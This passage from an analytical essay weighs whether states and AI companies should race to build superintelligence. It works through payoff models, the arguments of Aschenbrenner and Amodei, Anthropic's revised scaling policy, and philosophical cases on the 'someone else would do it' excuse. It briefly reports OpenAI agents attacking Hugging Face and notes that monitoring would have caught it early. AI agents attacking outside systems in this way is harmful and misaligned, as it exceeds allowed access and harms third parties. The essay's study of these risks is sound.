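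A country benefits from winning the race only if it gets past all three dangers. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, its overall chance would be 51%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a well-informed state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, which makes the contest a trust dilemma. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

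The argument is strong against anyone who wants to race because the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Someone who expects the winner to gain only a large but temporary lead can reject that assumption, and can then also discount much of the danger of war and of a coup. But if the lead is temporary, a competitor could survive losing the race, which removes the most urgent reason to race.

A small chance of these disasters may be worth taking if the prize is large enough, as in the first row of the table above. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude too quickly that any non-negligible chance is enough to make both states prefer restraint.

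They also acknowledge that a state may build superintelligence despite a risk to everyone. In their example, the United States is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, since 10% is the lower risk. But suppose it thinks extinction is worse than domination, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back then means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of domination, while going ahead means a 10% chance of extinction. If winning brings no other benefit, the United States should hold back as long as it thinks extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

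### Whether a race would lead to war

States have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, but there are reasons to doubt they would do so over AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an enormous risk by bombing the other's data centres. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

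The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at an accelerating rate. A race would also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

War could also start without a deliberate decision to stop a rival's project. A country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation. Governments can count planes and missiles but have no good way to measure AI, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A government might also fire first in a crisis if it feared, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find its submarines.

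A government that dismisses superintelligence has no reason to race for it, so advocates of racing gain little by objecting that governments will not take it seriously. Nuclear deterrence is a better reason to doubt that war would follow, because it also restrains governments that understand the stakes. War is therefore less certain than Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests. But even a small chance of war can change a country's best choice. In the two-country example, a 1% chance of a war in which each side lost 200 would add 2 to the shared loss, enough that neither country would be tempted to hurry alone.

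Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. In a trust dilemma, a false belief that the other side is racing does as much harm as a true one. They warn that American talk of a race could push China into racing.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when restraint starts to serve a state's own interest, for two states that each choose once whether to race or pause. *The Manhattan Trap* does not include this calculation.

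If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1 and does as well as the winner if W is 0. If superintelligence escapes control, both states get −C. C can be greater than 1, so a state can regard catastrophe as far worse than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues' model allowed this only when enmity was low.

If the winner paused, its system is certain to be safe. If it raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, but it is a judgement, because those surveys did not ask how much danger racing would add. In the formulas, a state's safety level s is therefore 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. The expected utility of state i, its average result weighted by probability, when its rival is state j is:

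EU = P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The first bracket is what state i can expect if it wins, and the second is what it can expect if its rival wins.

The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 in capability. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the formula, however, one side always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

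If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time, so its expected payoff is about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or 0.695 − 0.1226C. This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so each state then does best to pause as long as its rival does.

If the rival is certain to race, a state that also races has an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses wins only 18% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.182 − 0.1226C. Pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

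The second threshold is so much higher because a lone pause does little to prevent catastrophe. The rival keeps racing and will probably win, so the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, while it cuts the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%.

Three values of C give three different results:

| C | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Pause while the other races | Both race | Best choice |
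|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |

If W is 0.7, so that a safe loser still gets 0.3, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. For a state whose chance of winning is P when both states make the same choice, the general formulas are:

- Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
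- Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and B is (1 − s)/σ.

### What the second threshold means

With W = 1, a C of 8.9 means that the gap between a safe defeat and catastrophe is 8.9 times the gap between a safe victory and a safe defeat. Anyone who regards extinction as far worse than defeat will have a C well above this. For example, a state that values victory at 10, defeat at −10 and extinction at −1,000 has a C of 49.5.

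The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied the opposite, that defeat was worse than nuclear war, which would put C at zero or below. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

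Above the second threshold, a state that is sure its rival will race, and will probably win, still does better by its own standards if it pauses. Fear of the rival therefore gives it no good reason to race, even if it cares about nobody else. Below the threshold, self-interest favours racing against a rival that races, so anyone who thinks racing is still wrong has to give another reason, such as what the state owes to everyone else it would endanger.

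### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind it races. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give these ranges of C for each world:

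| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A leader may win even if it is careful. With an advantage of 0.2, it wins 88% of the time if both states pause and 62% of the time if it pauses while the other races. The state behind is more tempted to race, since it will probably lose otherwise. But if C is above 3.6, even that state would rather let a careful leader win than take the risk of trying to overtake it. A state that is well ahead therefore has a weaker case for racing, even to protect its lead, than one that is level with its rival.

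The race is never a game of Chicken in this model, whatever the size of the lead. Only the winner's safety matters, so a second racer adds little danger. A state that is tempted to race against a careful rival is therefore always tempted to race against a reckless one too.

### Testing the assumptions

The second threshold is sensitive to its assumptions. The first four rows below come from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, and each of the other rows changes an assumption that the formulas hold fixed.

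| Change to the example with equal capability | Pause if rivals pause | Pause even if rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W is 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Less luck (σ = 0.05) | 2.2 | 53 |
| A racing winner causes catastrophe 5% of the time, with the same gain in speed | 6.8 | 32 |
| Five equal states instead of two | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| A pausing winner still causes catastrophe 5% of the time | 2.7 | 13.8 |

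Luck matters a great deal because it determines how likely a state is to win if it pauses alone. Extra competitors make pausing alone less attractive, since any of them may win recklessly. Even so, a state with a C of 49.5 should pause alone in every row except the one with less luck.

Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states put the same value on C. Suppose instead that one puts it at 5 and the other, which doubts the danger, puts it at 1. The doubter will race whatever the first state does, and the first state, knowing this, will race too. If the first state had put C at 10, it would have paused alone. Agreement about the danger therefore matters most when neither state is frightened enough to stop by itself.

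States act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the true danger. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity, and a declaration the same year in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks. These are good evidence of growing concern, but we can learn little from them about how governments compare catastrophe with defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump, who has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

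People may also fail to respond to a danger they know about, as participants did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Once the maximum chance of a setback was above about 13%, two players who both stayed safe could expect to earn more than two who both took risks. Yet levels far above that made no difference to how people played.

In reality, states and companies can change course more than once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Danger begins when the best AI system gets ahead of safety research. Each company's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Racing is the stable outcome when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Above (1 − g)α, a company does better to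 slow down for a while even if its rival always races. Between these two thresholds, either racing or pacing can be stable. If safety research moves at 90% of the companies' top speed instead of 50%, both thresholds fall by four-fifths, so companies have reason to slow down at a much lower hazard.

Timing also matters. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leading company may prefer to keep racing, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

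*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can each stop for good. If each can see at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they will stop before the danger outweighs the gain from going further alone, because the first to stop can count on the other to follow. This no longer holds if news of a stop travels slowly or either company suspects that its rival will never stop. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values, time counted in years, and an average delay of two years before news of a stop arrives, both companies race to certain disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race forever. Above 17%, endless racing becomes less likely as each grows more confident that the other is rational. These percentages are low because the danger in the example is extreme,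 with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year.

Getting news about a rival sooner does not always help. A company then loses less by stopping first, but it also loses less by racing until the other company has stopped. If each waits for the other to stop first, neither stops.

The case for stopping alone depends most on the assumption that a paused state can still win. Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but in their model it works like careful development and always ends with somebody building superintelligence. A state that really halts cannot win, and if its rival races with a 15% risk, the risk stays at 15%. With W = 1, racing is then the better reply by 0.425 however large C is, so the second threshold disappears. The first threshold remains, because if a mutual halt is worth 0.5 to each state, each will prefer it to racing alone when C is above about 2.3.

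A complete halt can serve a state's own interest against a determined rival only if the state's racing would have added to the danger. If two racers created a 20% risk and one created 15%, the second threshold would return, at a C of 8. There are good reasons to expect some added danger, since two projects can fail separately and each may make the other hurry. In Gan's model of three AI companies, when one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow down, but only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would if all three adopted that pace.

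## The case for building it before a rival does, and whether its premises hold

A developer that halts completely leaves the work to any rival that carries on. People who think AI might kill everyone but still defend building it often start from this fact. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for an American effort in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei defends Anthropic's work on similar grounds. Their combined case runs as follows:

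1. If a careful developer does not build superintelligence, someone else will.
2. That rival would take fewer precautions, or would use the system to oppress people.
3. A developer that is well ahead can use some of its lead to make the system safer.
4. A leading developer also influences the rules and habits of its whole industry.
5. So a careful developer reduces the danger by building superintelligence first.

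### The argument at its strongest

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. The coalition's weapons were perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make that much progress within a few years. A dictator with superintelligence could also replace his soldiers and police with machines that never disobey, so he need not fear a coup or an uprising.

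The danger of losing control is part of Aschenbrenner's reason for racing. If the United States were only two months ahead of China, he thinks it would rush from human-level AI to superintelligence without a break. If it were two years ahead, it could "cash in" part of the lead by stopping for six months at a critical moment, or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. He doubts that a treaty could provide the same time, because if a lead of a few months might be decisive, each side would be too tempted to break the treaty with a secret crash programme.

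Amodei applies the argument to companies as well as countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He wants democracies to deny those states advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would slow those states by a few years at most, and democracies could use that time to build more carefully. In November Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely.

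People can accept this argument even if they think AI is dangerous. Someone who expects a careless developer to kill everyone has an especially strong reason to want a careful one to be ahead, provided that care reduces the risk.

### How likely the rival must be to succeed

Suppose that a country can build superintelligence first with a 10% risk of extinction, and that its rival's system would carry a 20% risk. The country may still do better to hold back, because the rival might never succeed. If the rival has a 40% chance of success, the risk from holding back is 8% (40% of 20%). Building first lowers the risk only if the rival would otherwise have more than a 50% chance of success. If racing raises the country's own risk to 15%, that threshold rises to 75%.

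A rival's victory could be terrible even if everyone survives. Suppose it is one-fifth as bad as extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss when the rival succeeds is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2), or 0.36. The two thresholds then fall to 0.10/0.36 and 0.15/0.36, about 28% and 42%. In general, building first is the better choice if

p > r / [q + (1 − q)b]

where p is the chance that the rival succeeds if the country holds back, r is the extinction risk if the country builds, q is the risk if the rival does, and b is how bad a rival's safe victory is compared with extinction.

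| Assumptions | Threshold for p, counting only extinction | Threshold if a rival's safe victory is one-fifth as bad |
|---|---|---|
| The country's risk is 10%, the rival's 20% | 50% | 28% |
| Racing raises the country's risk to 15% | 75% | 42% |
| A long lead lets the country cut its risk to 5% | 25% | 14% |
| The country's risk is 10%, but the rival would finish later and more safely, with a risk of 12% | 83% | 34% |
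| The country races at 15% and has a two-in-three chance of finishing first; the rival's risk is 20% | 83% | 61% |
| The same, but the race raises the rival's risk to 30% | 100% | 69% |
| Both risks are 95% | 100% | 99% |

All these inputs are invented. The formula also assigns the country's own safe victory the same value as a world without superintelligence. The thresholds would be lower if it counted new medicines, and higher if it counted the chance that the winning government uses the system against its own citizens.

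Even so, the sum shows how much the case for building depends on facts about the rival. For the case to hold, the rival must be both worse and likely to succeed. A country that enters a race it may lose can increase the danger even if its own project is the safer of the two.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or behave in public as though it were racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour racing. That interest is a good reason to ask for independent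 evidence, though it does not make the story false.

There has not been much evidence that China intends to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, notes a journalist's finding that the commission cited no evidence of such a plan. He found that the Chinese Communist Party seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI.

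Scott Alexander's 2025 post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts models that are one or two years behind while it spends about a decade catching up in chips, and it hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the United States does. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest would hardly accept such a gap. Alexander names Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, as one prominent exception to the general Chinese disbelief in superintelligence.

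Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and never claimed that China was already racing. He expected soaring AI revenue and the early automation of software engineering to get the CCP's attention. He thought China would then be a formidable competitor, because it could already make adequate chips and had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

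AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic, yet in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing. That counts against Aschenbrenner's prediction, but not decisively, because most of their evidence on China is from 2025 and early 2026, and they cite a news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The safest conclusion is that China wants to be strong in AI and could start racing, but nobody has shown it is racing for superintelligence now.

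Rivals other than China might also build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let many groups build it on ordinary hardware in the long run. If so, someone will probably build it eventually unless governments find a way to prevent it. But researchers could use a delay to make it safer, which weakens the case for building it now. In the table, the threshold rises from 50% to 83% if a later rival would run a risk of 12% instead of 20%.

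Defenders of building can reply that extra time is useful only if researchers have powerful models to study. Amodei made this objection to the pause proposed in 2023. But he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his account, a delay would now be useful even without stronger models.

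### Whether an American race would start a Chinese one

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, an American race might make it start. Mateusz thinks the commission's proposal could create the race it was meant to win. He compares the proposal to the Manhattan Project, which led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear weapons.

American progress can help China as well as frighten it. Aschenbrenner thought China's best route to advanced AI was to build more data centres than the United States and steal American algorithms, and that poor security at American laboratories made the theft easy. If he was right, each American advance also brings China closer to advanced AI.

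Suppose an adviser puts the chance of Chinese success at 80% because China will copy American methods. The adviser cannot use that figure in the calculation if the United States holds back, since there would be fewer American methods to copy. The right figure might be 40%, which is below the threshold in several rows of the table.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to tighten security at the laboratories. That would make American progress less useful to China but no less frightening, and a secret project might frighten China more. He could also reply that China would race anyway once AI became valuable enough. This is a good reply for commercial AI, because China has strong reason to copy profitable products. It is less convincing for a government project whose declared aim is dominance, because China could hardly ignore a plan to make its army useless, even if it might have ignored a foreign company's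 coding assistant.

The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race for survival either. It has loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell H200s, which are powerful AI chips, to China under certain conditions. Alexander complains that some people who oppose safety rules because of the race with China also support selling it chips.

A single company has much less reason than a country to doubt that its rivals are racing. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly continue, so the chance that someone else builds advanced AI would hardly change. The claim that someone will build it is therefore a much stronger defence of one company than of the United States, which could restrain all its companies at once.

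### Whether it matters who builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that the right people could make superintelligence safe. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their book, argues that an AI doesn't simply pick up the preferences of the people closest to it. Physicists understood the reactor at Chernobyl, and its operators had safety manuals, though they neglected them. AI developers have no such manual, because nobody understands the inner workings of their systems well enough to write one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that everyone will die no matter who wins the race.

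If they are right about alignment, their conclusion follows. When both risks are 95%, a country gains almost nothing by building first, even if it dreads the rival's victory. With a threshold of 99%, the rival would have to be virtually certain to succeed.

Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair for superintelligence, since Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it.

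Care seems to make some difference to the safety of present systems. OpenAI's monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack early if they had been running, and Anthropic's newer models behaved better in the British replays. This is reasonable evidence that a careful developer is safer than a careless one today, but weak evidence about systems that can outwit their monitors. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, and so concedes that the case for building depends on this belief.

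It is also unclear whether China would be less careful. Aschenbrenner admits that the Communist Party might decide AI threatens its rule and regulate it heavily, though he would not count on that happening. A party determined to keep power has a selfish reason to fear any system it cannot control. The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved American models, but that may only be because American companies and their testers publish more.

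Even if a Chinese superintelligence were as safe from accidents as an American one, a dictatorship could still misuse it. That is a reason to count a rival's safe victory as bad, as the table's last column does. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule at home does not by itself make a state a threat to other countries. Readers who agree would use a smaller penalty for a rival's safe victory, which moves the thresholds back towards 50% and 75%.

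### What the winner would do next

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks people who want to race what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China. China's leaders realise their mistake, declare an emergency and start catching up, helped by the knowledge that AGI is possible. The United States could use its year to hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, share the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China had AGI too.

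Gwern thinks governments usually choose something easier over a drastic plan, and that if they do so here, winning the race will have achieved little. He gives the atomic bomb as a precedent. The United States began building it to beat Hitler, and continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious project. Its success ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow before the Soviets had one, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it.

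Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win the race. The United States would not interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with nuclear power.

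China would have to trust a promise from a country that could soon disarm it. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could locate submarines and destroy a nuclear arsenal before its owner could use it. He can answer that a country with no chance of winning may accept a bad deal because its alternatives are worse. That is plausible once the American lead is overwhelming. Before then, China would have reason to sabotage the project, which would risk war.

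Rendall and colleagues add that the plan needs an American government that wants a safety regime. They note that the Trump administration has announced a policy of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner could reply that a different government might behave better, but a country deciding whether to race can't be sure who will be in power when it wins.

The lead might also be less decisive than Aschenbrenner expects. Rendall and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, which argues that spying could make any advantage short-lived. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. The Gulf War, which showed how technology can destroy an army, is therefore a poor guide to whether technology can control a country. China is also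 much stronger than any of those opponents.

If a lead does not bring lasting control, an American victory is worth less, but a Chinese victory is also less frightening. People who want to race can reply that a dictatorship might use levels of violence that a democracy would refuse to use, so the same lead could bring it lasting control. This is a strong reason to prevent a large Chinese lead but a weaker reason to seek a large American one, since the United States could also prevent Chinese dominance by staying roughly level or by reaching an agreement that held both countries back.

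### Whether caution costs the lead

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules would let China win the AI race. Alexander calculates that the rules under discussion in 2025 would add very little to the cost of building a model. They would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train. People at AI companies told him that delays and extra staff would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next set of demands, such as outside audits.

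By his estimate, the United States then had ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. If rules added 2% to costs, the advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8. If each tenfold increase adds one to two years to the lead, the loss would be three to six days.

Chip sales matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and only about twice as much if the United States allowed the sales then under discussion. On the same scale, a twofold advantage is worth about four to seven months. Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead, because security that keeps an AI system from escaping also makes spying harder.

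These figures are more than a year old and the rules in question are modest, so the figures don't show that the United States could stop for a year by itself and remain ahead. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead or half of a one-year lead. Defenders of racing are right that caution on this scale would give up much of the lead, but they are wrong to use this as an argument against audits and testing.

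Companies have shorter leads over one another, so even a few weeks may matter to them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its next leading model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

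A rise in the share price suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much commercial harm. It is weak evidence about the effect of a longer delay, and a company can continue its research while it delays a release. Still, Amodei wrote in January that even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", and by September he was calling for a slowdown. His earlier confidence that restraint was impossible is a reason to be cautious about similar claims now.

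### What Anthropic promises to do with a lead

The argument for building first assumes that a leader will use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic has made written safety promises and has changed them because of its rivals. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That promise did not depend on what other companies did.

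Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

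The policy has three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
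| There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| There is "strong evidence" that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

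The promise that applies to a company in the lead resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of cashing in a lead. But neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that people who fear a race worry about most. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

In a trust dilemma, it makes sense to promise to be careful if others are too. But the condition on Anthropic's promise is very hard to meet. Anthropic needs strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful, so one careless company releases it from the promise. If all the leading companies adopted the same policy, each could point to another's carelessness, and none would ever have to delay.

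Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A conditional promise that a company keeps is better than an absolute one that it abandons under pressure. But the earlier promise put more pressure on Anthropic to have safeguards ready in time than the new one does. The six-week delay shows that the company will sometimes hold back without being obliged to. That is reassuring about its present leaders, but it does not bind future ones.

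### Whether a place at the frontier makes others safer

Amodei's remaining reason for building is that it gives Anthropic influence. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but it has some independent support. GovAI reports that 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, and that such frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

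A published framework does not guarantee safe conduct, however. OpenAI had one when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's example can also weaken other companies' commitments, since those that copied its promise to pause may copy its retreat from that promise. Its influence over governments is limited too. Amodei wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's proposals for chip controls and regulation.

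Amodei also admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A company can do more to pull others towards safer practices if it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

Suppose three careless companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and whichever does so would run a 20% risk of extinction. If a fourth company with a 10% risk joins them and is as likely to win as the others, the average risk falls to 17.5%. But the extra competition could easily raise every company's risk by 2.5 percentage points, which would cancel the reduction. In Gan's model, a fourth racing company adds six points to the risk of catastrophe, although the companies there are equally careful and the risk starts much higher.

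If the careful company instead persuades its three rivals to cut their risks from 20% to 15%, without making anyone hurry, the average falls to 13.75%. Most of the improvement then comes from the rivals' better behaviour rather than from the chance that the careful company wins. Anthropic's best defence is therefore that it makes its competitors safer. To judge it, outsiders would need to know whether those competitors take precautions they otherwise would not have taken, and whether Anthropic's progress has made them hurry.

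## Whether it excuses an act that someone else would have done it

Many people who work on AI defend their work by saying that someone else would do it if they stopped, so they make nothing worse. This is a more modest defence than a company's claim to be a good influence, which requires showing that the company improves things. But an act can be clearly wrong even if someone else would otherwise have done it, so better forecasts about rivals will not settle whether this defence is a good excuse.

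The excuse sounds more plausible when someone else is more likely to do the same thing. An engineer at an AI company may know that her employer would replace her next week. If three companies are at the frontier, each knows that the other two would go on without it. But a state may have only one rival, which is a year behind and may never succeed.

### The scientist, the chemist and the captives

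The classic discussion of this excuse is a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. In its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), he describes a scientist who works on chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. If the excuse is good, it excuses almost any act, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer.

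Most people would reject the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for a strict consequentialist, who judges an act only by comparing its results with those of the alternatives. If the same weapons will appear at the same time whether or not the scientist takes the job, then on this view the weapons are no reason to refuse it, and the salary is a reason to accept.

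The philosopher Bernard Williams used two similar cases to criticise utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that aims at the greatest happiness. They come from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), and an abridged version appears in Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in chemical warfare research, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to someone likely to pursue the research with more zeal. Jim is visiting a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg him to accept.

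A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job and Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George and probably right about Jim, though he doesn't find Jim's case obvious. He objects that utilitarianism leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George has built his life around certain convictions, and Williams finds it absurd to demand that he drop them whenever other people's plans make that useful.

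Critics doubt that it matters so much whose plans cause the trouble. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* gives the example of a famine. Should someone's decision to send money depend on whether drought or a corrupt government caused it? Glover thinks that a man who keeps his hands clean while others suffer for it cares too much about his own virtue. If Jim could not bring himself to shoot, we might admire him without thinking that he chose rightly.

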